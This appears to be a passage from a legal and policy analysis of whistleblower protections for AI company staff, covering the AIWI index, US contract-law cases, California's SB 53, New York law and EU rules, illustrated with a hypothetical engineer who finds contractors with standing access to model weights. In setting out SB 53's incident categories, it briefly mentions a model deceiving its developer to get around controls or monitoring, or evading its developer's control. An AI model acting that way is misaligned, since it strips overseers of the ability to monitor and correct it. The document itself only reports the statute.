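The item closest to the engineer's problem is whether a company protects reports of inadequate risk management, including poor cybersecurity. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all received 10 out of 10. Those scores are hard to reconcile with the two published texts, neither of which clearly covers weak security as such. Anthropic told the institute that its broader internal policy, which outsiders can't read, covers violations of law, company policies and its standards. The scores may accurately reflect what these companies intend, but an engineer relying on them would still need to find policy language that protects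 her.

The institute also had a panel of outside experts grade each company's governance, including its record with whistleblowers. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. They criticized Meta most sharply, because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. The institute advised Meta to strengthen its whistleblower protections and bring its culture into line with its policy.

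### The case for publication

Of the benefits of publishing a policy, AIWI stresses outside criticism most. Lawyers and researchers can point out a missing appeal process or a conflict of interest before an employee runs into it. OpenAI and Anthropic both improved their policies after first publishing them, which modestly supports this argument, but nobody has shown that outside criticism caused the changes.

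Publishing a policy also creates a record of what a company used to promise. Because both versions of OpenAI's policy are public, outsiders could see that the company had dropped its ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters. If Google or Meta removed a similar protection from an internal policy, staff might not notice unless they had kept the old text. A dismissed worker also loses access to the company's internal site, and with it the policy she may need to show a lawyer.

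Job seekers can use published policies to compare employers. An applicant can already see that OpenAI sets deadlines for misconduct reports and that Anthropic's RSP sets none. Few people will choose a job for this reason, but security engineers are hard to recruit, and some may well ask about these policies.

Publishing a policy can help current staff even if they already have access to it internally. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and found that many did not know or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One said that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI doesn't claim that these interviews are representative, but it makes sense to worry about being noticed at a company that logs what its staff open. An engineer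 could read a public policy on her own device before anyone at work knew she was thinking of reporting something.

### The replies to it

Some defenders of secrecy reply that a company's policy is little evidence of its practice. A company can publish an excellent policy and ignore it, or keep its policy private and protect its staff well. AIWI agrees that publication doesn't guarantee protection, which is partly why it asks for Level 2. OpenAI's policy was already public when two employees say they warned its executives in vain before the Hugging Face attack.

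This reply is a good argument for going beyond Level 1. It is a weak argument against reaching Level 1, because readers need to know what a company promised before they can judge whether it kept the promise.

Companies can also object that publishing a policy means spending time reviewing an internal document, removing sensitive details and answering critics who seize on an unlucky phrase. They may then get little credit for a good policy and a lot of blame for a flawed one. This objection has some force, since Google scored well in the index with survey answers alone.

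For companies of this size, however, the drawbacks of publishing are small. Meta already distributes its policy to all its personnel, so the policy is unlikely to contain closely guarded secrets, and AIWI points out that competitors gain nothing useful from a description of reporting procedures. A company can redact any sensitive parts, as Anthropic did. Firms in other industries, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, Heineken and the bank ABN Amro, publish their policies. A company worried about being misread could instead let an independent auditor examine the policy and publish an opinion. Outsiders would then learn whether the policy was sound, though a dismissed worker would have no text to quote.

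Level 2 raises a more serious difficulty, because published figures might identify a reporter at a small company. An example is a statement that staff made two security reports last year and that one reporter has since left. The company could reduce this risk by combining several years or publishing ranges. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that AIWI cites, 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases, which suggests that such problems are manageable.

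AIWI also argues that publishing a policy is good for business, but its evidence mostly concerns the use of reporting systems. It cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. Reports may help managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid fines, but neither explanation depends on whether a company's policy was public.

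### Can a worker sue on the promise itself?

AIWI asks for a statement of enforceable rights because US courts disagree about whether employees can enforce a company's policy without one. The cases below concern handbooks and codes of conduct in general, but a court would apply the same rules to an AI company's whistleblowing policy.

Courts in many states treat some handbook promises as implied contracts, which need no signature because a court infers them from what the company wrote and did. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a manual promising to dismiss staff only for good cause could bind the company. The court also said that a clear and prominent disclaimer would have prevented this, and employers across the country added disclaimers.

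In *Lobosco v. New York Telephone Co./NYNEX* (2001), New York's highest court considered a promise very similar to the AI companies' promises. In its code of conduct, the telephone company told employees to report misconduct and promised that they would suffer no reprisals, but it also stated that the code was not a contract. An employee who said the company had fired him for reporting misconduct sued for breach of the promise and lost. The court reasoned that someone who relies on a manual's promise must also accept its disclaimer.

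California law is somewhat more favourable to workers. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), the state's Supreme Court allowed an employee to argue that years of good reviews, assurances of job security and written termination guidelines had created an implied contract. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the court held that a disclaimer in a handbook does not always rule out an implied contract. A judge should read the disclaimer together with the company's other documents and practices, although a clearer and more prominent disclaimer makes such a contract less likely. The court also left open whether Bechtel had to follow its own written layoff procedures even if it could otherwise dismiss staff at will.

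A signed agreement is much harder to overcome. Brook Dore claimed that his employer had led him to expect dismissal only for cause, but he had signed a letter stating that his employment was at will and that the company could end it at any time. In *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that the letter prevailed. An engineer at a Californian AI company may well have signed something similar.

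Her lawyer could answer that a ban on retaliation is much narrower than a promise of job security. The company can still dismiss her for any reason except retaliation, so the ban and the at-will letter don't conflict. The employer would reply that "at any time" has no exceptions. *Foley*, *Guz* and *Dore* don't settle which reading is right, because all three workers claimed that their employers needed good cause to dismiss them.

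She might have a stronger claim if the company demoted her instead of firing her, because an at-will clause that mentions only termination may not cover a demotion. In *Scott v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1995), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict for two engineers whose employer had demoted them in breach of an implied contract based partly on its personnel policies. But she would still have to prove her losses from the demotion, which is difficult if her pay stayed the same.

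A company can also change its promise. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the same court let an employer end a job-security policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without interfering with vested benefits. An AI company could probably withdraw its ban on retaliation in the same way, but an employee who had already made a report would have a good argument that the old promise still protected her.

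Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a clear promise that someone reasonably relied on and was harmed by relying on, even without a contract. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a man resigned from his job because another company had offered him one, which it then withdrew. A California appeals court allowed him to claim from that company the future wages he would have earned at his old job, even though that job was at will. The engineer could argue that she reported because the company promised not to punish her, and that she would otherwise have kept her job. She would need evidence that she knew about the promise and acted on it, such as a report that quotes the policy. A disclaimer would weaken this argument too, because the company would say her reliance was unreasonable.

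An employee could claim fraud over a broken promise not to retaliate only if the company never meant to keep it. The California Supreme Court allowed such a claim in *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), where an employer had allegedly persuaded a man to move across the country with assurances it knew were false. A company that sincerely bans retaliation and breaks the ban two years later has not committed this kind of fraud.

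Californian workers have been able to sue over dismissals that violate a fundamental public policy since *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which an employee said he was fired for refusing to help fix petrol prices. This claim doesn't depend on the company's promise, so a disclaimer can't defeat it. Workers can also recover punitive damages and damages for emotional distress, which they normally can't in a contract claim. But the public policy must come from a source such as a constitution, statute or regulation.

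An internal report can support a public-policy claim only if it serves a public interest. Foley had told an executive that the FBI was investigating Foley's new supervisor for embezzling from a previous employer. The court rejected his claim because the information served only his employer's private interest. Richard Green, a quality inspector, complained to his managers that their company was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the court let his claim proceed because federal regulations on aircraft safety existed to protect the public.

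A company that loses its model weights suffers a private loss, which makes the engineer's report look like Foley's. If a thief could use the model to hurt people, her report looks more like Green's, but she would need a law or regulation that requires the company to prevent this. The company's voluntary safety framework would not be enough.

A worker who has signed an at-will letter and is covered by a policy with a disclaimer therefore has a possible but weak contract claim. The company could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence that lets employees enforce the ban on retaliation despite any at-will term. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a sentence. AIWI advises assuming that a policy creates no rights without explicit wording to that effect, which is slightly stricter than California law but sensible for someone deciding whether to risk their job.

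### Is internal reporting riskier than going outside?

If a promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce, a worker may wonder whether to report internally at all. AIWI has cited two statistics that seem to answer this question. About 75 percent of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first, compared with 95 percent of people in documented retaliation cases.

Suppose both figures described the same 1,000 whistleblowers, of whom 100 suffered retaliation. Then 750 would have reported internally first and 250 would have gone straight outside. Of the 100 who suffered retaliation, 95 would come from the first group and 5 from the second. The risk would be 12.7 percent for internal reporters and 2 percent for the others, or about six times as high:

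(0.95 / 0.75) ÷ (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

But the two figures describe different groups. The first is from the SEC whistleblower programme's 2021 annual report to Congress, according to AIWI, and describes people who received awards. The SEC pays an award only when someone's information leads to successful enforcement with penalties above $1 million. In its annual reports, the SEC has calculated this share among company insiders and has included those who merely understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew of the problem.

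The origin of the 95 percent figure is less clear. It may be a version of Kohn and colleagues' figure of more than 90 percent. That figure is based on federal retaliation cases, which involve many subjects besides securities and which workers can bring even if their original report was incorrect.

Every award recipient eventually reported to the SEC. Someone who told only her manager can appear among the retaliation cases but never among the award recipients. The SEC figure therefore leaves out everyone who stayed inside the company, and probably understates how common internal reporting is among whistleblowers as a whole. Small changes in that share have a large effect on the result:

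| Share of all whistleblowers who report internally first | Relative risk if they are 95% of retaliation cases | Relative risk if they are 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 98% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A value of 1 means that internal and external reporting carry equal risk. If 98 percent of whistleblowers start inside the company, the same retaliation figures would make reporting internally look safer than reporting outside it. Nobody has a reliable count of all whistleblowers, so the two statistics can't even establish which route is riskier.

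The retaliation figure is also biased, because it includes only people who brought a case. One insider told AIWI that they expected using official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. An employee who quietly loses a project seldom sues, and nobody knows whether such quiet retaliation is more common after internal or external reports.

Still, some outside reports are probably safer, because the SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer and a company can't deliberately punish someone it doesn't suspect. This protection comes from anonymity, so a well-designed internal hotline could offer part of it. Anonymity would help the engineer less than most people, because she has already told her manager about the credentials.

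Where a worker reports a concern can also affect her legal rights. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the retaliation protections of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, do not cover someone who has reported only inside the company. Paul Somers had complained to senior managers and lost his job before he told the SEC anything. Other laws do protect internal reports, including the one Murray used against UBS, but a worker should find out whether the law she would rely on does so before she decides where to report.

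The SEC figure does support AIWI's argument that internal systems matter, since even people who end up at a regulator have usually tried their employer first. To measure the risk of reporting internally, researchers would need to know how many employees did so and what happened to each of them afterwards. Companies hold most of that information and would have to publish it to meet Level 2.

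## California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, its Labor Code provisions have forbidden AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, whether or not the company has published a whistleblower policy. The act also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can therefore break the law, so some reports about poor security are now reports of a legal violation.

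The act applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year are large frontier developers and have extra duties. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Law & AI, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. Anthropic has nonetheless written a compliance framework for the act.

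### Who is a covered employee

SB 53's own protection is only for a "covered employee". In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, this means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four such incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property.
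- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The engineer in the test case has a good claim to be covered, because her job is to protect weights from theft. The company could object that stealing weights causes no loss of property, since the thief leaves the original file in place. It could add that SB 53 doesn't count a fall in equity value as a loss. She could answer that a thief might use the model to rob other people, and that a secret loses its value once a rival has it.

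The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading of SB 53's whistleblower protections could cover anyone with any responsibility for information security. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only the members who work on catastrophic risks. The institute expects that a court may have to decide.

Companies can't wait for that decision, because they must notify covered employees of their rights. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, advises them to identify those employees. If the company has sent the engineer a notice, it will find it awkward to argue later that she wasn't covered. If she hasn't received one, she may still be covered, but the company will probably dispute it.

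### A danger that breaks no law

SB 53 protects two kinds of disclosure. For both, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so she is protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

One is a warning that the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the way a company develops, stores, uses or deploys a model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model doing one of three things:

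- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition of catastrophic risk includes storage, badly protected weights can create such a risk. The engineer would have to describe a chain of events in which somebody uses a contractor's login to copy the weights, removes the safeguards and uses the model to help make a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. That is plausible if the company's tests show the model can give such help, but she works on access controls and may never have seen the results.

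Her case is weaker if the model is dangerous mainly because it is good at hacking. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large, and a thief would presumably direct the model. The theft also doesn't fit easily under evading the developer's control, because the thief, not the model, does the evading.

The institute also fears that the threshold will discourage reports, because AI risks are new and hard to quantify. Taken literally, the threshold excludes a risk of 49 deaths, as well as a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. Even a report that meets the threshold might achieve little, since the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law.

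### A broken framework

The other protected disclosure is that the developer has violated the act's transparency provisions. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

This describes the engineer's case almost exactly. The model is unreleased, and it doesn't matter whether the contractors are internal or external. She only has to compare what the company promised in its framework with what the contractors' accounts allow them to do, without estimating casualties or waiting for a theft.

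An employee who reports contractors' standing access faces a difficulty because SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. If the company's framework allows contractors only temporary access that an employee has approved, their standing access breaches it. But if the framework promises only suitable controls, the company can argue that it thought its controls were suitable. The company may also redact details of the framework to protect its cybersecurity, so the employee might be unable to read the promise that the company broke. It must describe and justify any redactions as far as those cybersecurity concerns allow.

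In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the experts whose report shaped SB 53, Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned that protecting only reports of company policy violations would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by requiring a framework and by separately protecting reports of catastrophic danger. But a vague framework still leaves staff with fewer violations to report.

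SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the engineer has reported the credentials and the company then tells the public that it tightly restricts access to its weights, it will have trouble qualifying for that exception, at least if whoever approved the statement knew of her report.

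A frontier developer with lower revenues doesn't have to publish a framework, so an engineer there would need to find a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or show a catastrophic danger to be protected from retaliation.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. For this requirement, the act defines such incidents more narrowly than the Labor Code does, and stolen model weights count only if the theft results in death or injury. A company could therefore lose its best model to a foreign government and have no duty under this rule to tell the state, so an employee may have no violation to report if the company stays silent.

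### Where she can report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The engineer's manager has authority over her, so her first report to him can be protected even though he ignored it. She should still describe the breach in writing, because a routine note about permissions might not show that she suspected a violation.

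In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) complains that the act leaves unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Journalists are not on the act's list of recipients for protected disclosures, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the act doesn't expressly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

The institute also criticises the lack of confidentiality rules for reports to the state. SB 53 contains few such rules, but it lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The law that created the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

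The public can't obtain covered employees' reports through a records request. The Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. Because more people could then read the report, an engineer who reports an unfixed flaw has reason to leave out the technical steps for exploiting it until an investigator asks for them.

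### What developers must provide

Every frontier developer must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can post the notice in the workplace and send an equivalent one to new and remote staff, or write to each covered employee every year and obtain an acknowledgement. A large frontier developer must also do the following:

1. Provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act anonymously.
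2. Update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and on any action the company has taken.
3. Share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses.

The act requires monthly updates, which OpenAI's published policy omits, so the company can't just stop answering. The required quarterly reports make it hard for a manager to keep a warning from the board. But the act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation or fixing a flaw, so the company could tell the engineer every month that it was still considering the contractors' access.

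The act also does not define a "reasonable" process. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the company's own lawyers could run it, and that the act does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If only covered employees may use the channel, the company has fewer possible reporters to consider.

The institute also found that SB 53 lets an employee use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but bans retaliation against her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

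### Proof and remedies

FindLaw publishes the Labor Code section as it took effect in January. The section uses the same contributing-factor test and shifted burden of proof that Kruger applied in Lawson's case.

The employee can also ask a court for an injunction before the case is over. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section. In deciding on a temporary order, it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from using their rights. The order stays in force while the company appeals. Murray spent thirteen years out of his job while UBS fought his claim. An early order that kept the engineer in her job could preserve her salary and perhaps let her shares continue to vest. The company could still discipline her for unrelated conduct, and it might argue that any unauthorised test of the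 credentials was unrelated.

Lawyers disagree about what a whistleblower who sues for retaliation could recover. SB 53's whistleblower provisions mention injunctions and attorney's fees, and Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog, concludes that relief is limited to these. Luskin says that the provisions don't spell out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and predicts litigation over them. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that the whistleblower would be entitled to damages. Luskin adds that companies may still require employees to take retaliation disputes to private arbitration.

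The act preserves remedies under all other state laws, so this disagreement matters most to someone who reports a danger that involves no violation. If the engineer reports that her company violated its framework, she can also sue under section 1102.5. SB 53 may also provide the law she would need for a public-policy claim like Green's, because it requires companies to follow their published plans for securing weights to reduce catastrophic risk.

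The state's own penalties for retaliation are small. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections, according to the institute. That is 0.002 percent of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. A large developer that violates its framework faces up to $1 million per violation, but only the Attorney General can seek that penalty. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private individuals can't sue over such violations, but whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. The engineer could therefore sue over losing her job, but she couldn't sue to make the company close the contractors' accounts.

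### Section 1102.5 and everyone else

Employees who aren't covered by SB 53's special protection can still report violations of the act. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any California employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct it. WorkLawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law* notes that the section also protects employees who refuse to do something illegal. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights for uncovered employees and bars frontier developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from using them.

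SB 53 therefore helps ordinary employees mainly by creating new violations for them to report. Before 2026, a developer that violated its own safety framework was usually only breaking a promise. A large developer that does so now breaks state law, so an employee who reports the violation in confidence to a government official or a lawyer can also use the federal trade secret immunity.

The protection for a report to the Attorney General depends on who finds the credentials:

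| Who finds the credentials | Reports a catastrophic danger but no violation | Reports a breach of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A security engineer | Protected by SB 53 if she is a covered employee | Protected by section 1102.5, and by SB 53 if she is covered |
| A product engineer with no safety or security duties | Probably not protected by either law | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| An independent contractor | Not protected by either law | Not protected, unless a court treats him as an employee |

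The clearest gap in SB 53's protections concerns contractors. The Institute for Law & AI notes that AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. It thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that he is really an employee, but he would have to risk reporting before knowing whether a court agreed.

New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees. It also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken and only one person is at risk. An engineer there could report the credentials without estimating how many people might die, although she would still have to connect the theft to a danger to the public. New York kept this standard for AI companies when it passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Connecticut followed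 in May 2026 with an act that includes whistleblower protections for frontier models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so proposals in Washington to override state AI laws could remove its protections.

### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Legislators replaced that language in the first days of September 2025, shortly before the final votes. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) argues that the new wording only appears to protect most insiders.

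The Assembly committee's analysis supports part of this account. It says that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and lists the removal of contractors among the changes. They also dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed the definitions of some critical safety incidents to require actual harm. Another change broadened the bill by halving the casualty threshold, which was more than 100 people in an earlier draft that LawAI examined.

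Some early supporters regretted the result. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower group of protected people "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, said that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. This overstates the burden, because the employee needs only reasonable cause, but the threshold may look that way to someone deciding whether to report.

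Winshell also claims that, apart from predicted catastrophes, employees are protected only after harm has occurred. But the statute doesn't require harm before an employee can report a violation. It mentions death, injury or property loss in defining a critical safety incident, which helps determine who is covered. The engineer can therefore report a violation of the framework before anyone accesses the weights. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, was right when he told the newspaper he thought the protection applied before or after harm.

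Wiener also said that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports of unsafe practices that may not be illegal. That protection is new for California's AI companies, but Winshell found broader protections in federal laws for aviation, cars and railways and in California's health care law. Those laws cover contractors and don't require a disaster of a particular size.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI policy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the main defence of the narrower wording. He said that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use them unfairly, and that companies needed to protect their trade secrets. The concern about secrets is weaker because SB 53 protects reports only to authorities and people inside the company, not to the press, and every employee can already report a suspected violation to the government under section 1102.5. Gandhi's argument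 justifies limiting where people report better than it justifies excluding contractors, who may have the same access and knowledge.

Outsiders can't tell who asked for which change. Wiener's communications director said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to an earlier San Francisco Public Press article. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his office declined to name the people involved.

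### Enforcement since January 2026

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had violated the act by not following its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the act requires little more than adopting a plan and being honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law, but it isn't known to have brought a case over the allegation.

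In response to the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice asked anyone with information about this or similar cybersecurity risks to contact it. Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he repeated the request for information and said OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about other incidents.

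The suit alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. News reports mention no claim under SB 53. OpenAI replied that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

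The case could still help security whistleblowers. Bonta argues that inadequate security around dangerous models can violate a general state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation. An employee who reports a badly secured test environment could cite the suit to show that her suspicion was reasonable, even if OpenAI wins.

No retaliation claim under SB 53 is publicly known. Engineer Devin Kim has sued xAI under California law, but The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* dates his dismissal to September 2025, before the act took effect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the act as an experiment whose results depend on choices California is still making, such as how officials sort the information they receive about incidents.

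From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This should show whether anyone is reporting to the state, but it won't show how many employees reported only to their company or what happened to those employees afterwards.

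## European Union law

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people from retaliation when they report breaches of EU law in certain areas. An engineer at an American AI company in Dublin therefore has rights that her colleagues in San Francisco lack. Since 2 August 2026, the areas covered have included the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The act requires companies to secure their most powerful models, so reporting badly guarded model weights can now count as reporting a breach. It is less clear whether this applies to unreleased models.

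The EU Whistleblower Directive sets minimum standards that each member state had to write into its own law by December 2021. Member states may give whistleblowers stronger protection, and an employee who sues will normally rely on her country's statute rather than on the directive.

### Who and what the directive covers

The EU Whistleblower Directive gives contractors, whom California's SB 53 leaves out, the same protection as employees. It also covers trainees, volunteers, shareholders, directors and anyone who works under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. Former staff are protected too, and so are job applicants who learn of a breach while applying. Employers also may not retaliate against a whistleblower's colleagues or relatives, or against anyone who helps the whistleblower make the report.

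A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the relevant EU rules. A reporter can act on a reasonable suspicion, and can report a breach that hasn't happened yet but very likely will. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the directive's scope, so she keeps her protection if she makes a reasonable mistake about the law. She doesn't have to predict mass casualties, as she might have to under SB 53. But the directive doesn't cover weak security that doesn't breach any EU rule.

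### Internal channels and outside authorities

Companies with 50 or more workers must run a confidential internal channel. An impartial person or department must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months after that, tell the person who made it what the company has done or plans to do, and why. The company could still tell the engineer that it will close the contractors' accounts next year, but it would have to give her its reasons.

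The company must open its internal reporting channel to its own workers, but it can choose whether to include contractors. A contractor with access to the model weights may therefore have no official way to report a security concern to the AI company, even though the directive protects contractors who report to an authority.

Anyone may report to an outside authority without reporting internally first, although member states must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. Internal reports have the same protection as external ones. Paul Somers, who lost his Dodd-Frank claim because he had complained only to his managers, would not have lost for that reason under the directive.

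People who handle a report may not reveal who made it, or any details that would identify the whistleblower, without the whistleblower's explicit consent, unless a law requires disclosure for an investigation or a court case. Each member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. If an employer works out who sent an anonymous report, the sender is still protected from retaliation.

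### When a whistleblower may go public

A whistleblower who takes her information to the public keeps her protection in three situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report before that, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because it could cause irreversible damage.
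- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

Saunders's hypothetical employee Eve, who spoke to a reporter after 30 days of silence from her company, would not meet the first condition because she never reported to an authority. The condition covering a danger of irreversible damage fits exposed model weights better, since a company can't take back a stolen copy.

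Even then, the whistleblower escapes liability only if she reasonably believed she had to disclose the information to reveal the breach. The engineer could probably tell a newspaper that dozens of contractors can access the weights, but she would struggle to justify publishing where the files are stored.

### The reversed burden of proof

In court, the worker must show that she made a report and later suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". In California, by contrast, the worker must first show that her report contributed to the punishment.

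If these rules had applied to Aschenbrenner's dismissal, and his memo had described a breach of EU law, he could easily have proved that he sent the memo and lost his job. OpenAI would then have had to justify firing him over the brainstorming document. It might have succeeded, since the directive's article on proof doesn't cover cases where an employer has both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one.

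European Union law lists 15 groups of forbidden forms of retaliation. They include negative performance assessments, industry-wide blacklisting, psychiatric referrals and early termination of a contract for services, which is how a company would usually punish a contractor. National law must provide full compensation and, where appropriate, temporary relief during the case. Employees can't sign these rights away, even in an agreement to arbitrate future disputes.

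If a report meets the directive's conditions, disclosing trade secrets in it is also lawful. The reporter isn't liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. An engineer can therefore use files she has permission to open, but logging in with a contractor's password to get evidence would be much riskier.

### Article 87 and the 2026 omnibus

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them. In 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to Article 87 or to its starting date of 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August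 2028, so employees can't report breaches of those duties until then. The cybersecurity duty for the most powerful models was already in force.

The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before Article 87 did. The explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that national law may lag behind in some member states and suggests that people seek advice before they report.

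### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened its own whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). People can use it if they have a professional connection to a provider of such models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as eligible.

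The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets users write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out their names. They can then follow the report's progress and answer questions anonymously through a secure inbox. People without a professional connection can use the Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires their identity and contact details.

The tool can hide an engineer's name from the AI Office, but her employer could still identify her from its access logs once the office starts asking questions.

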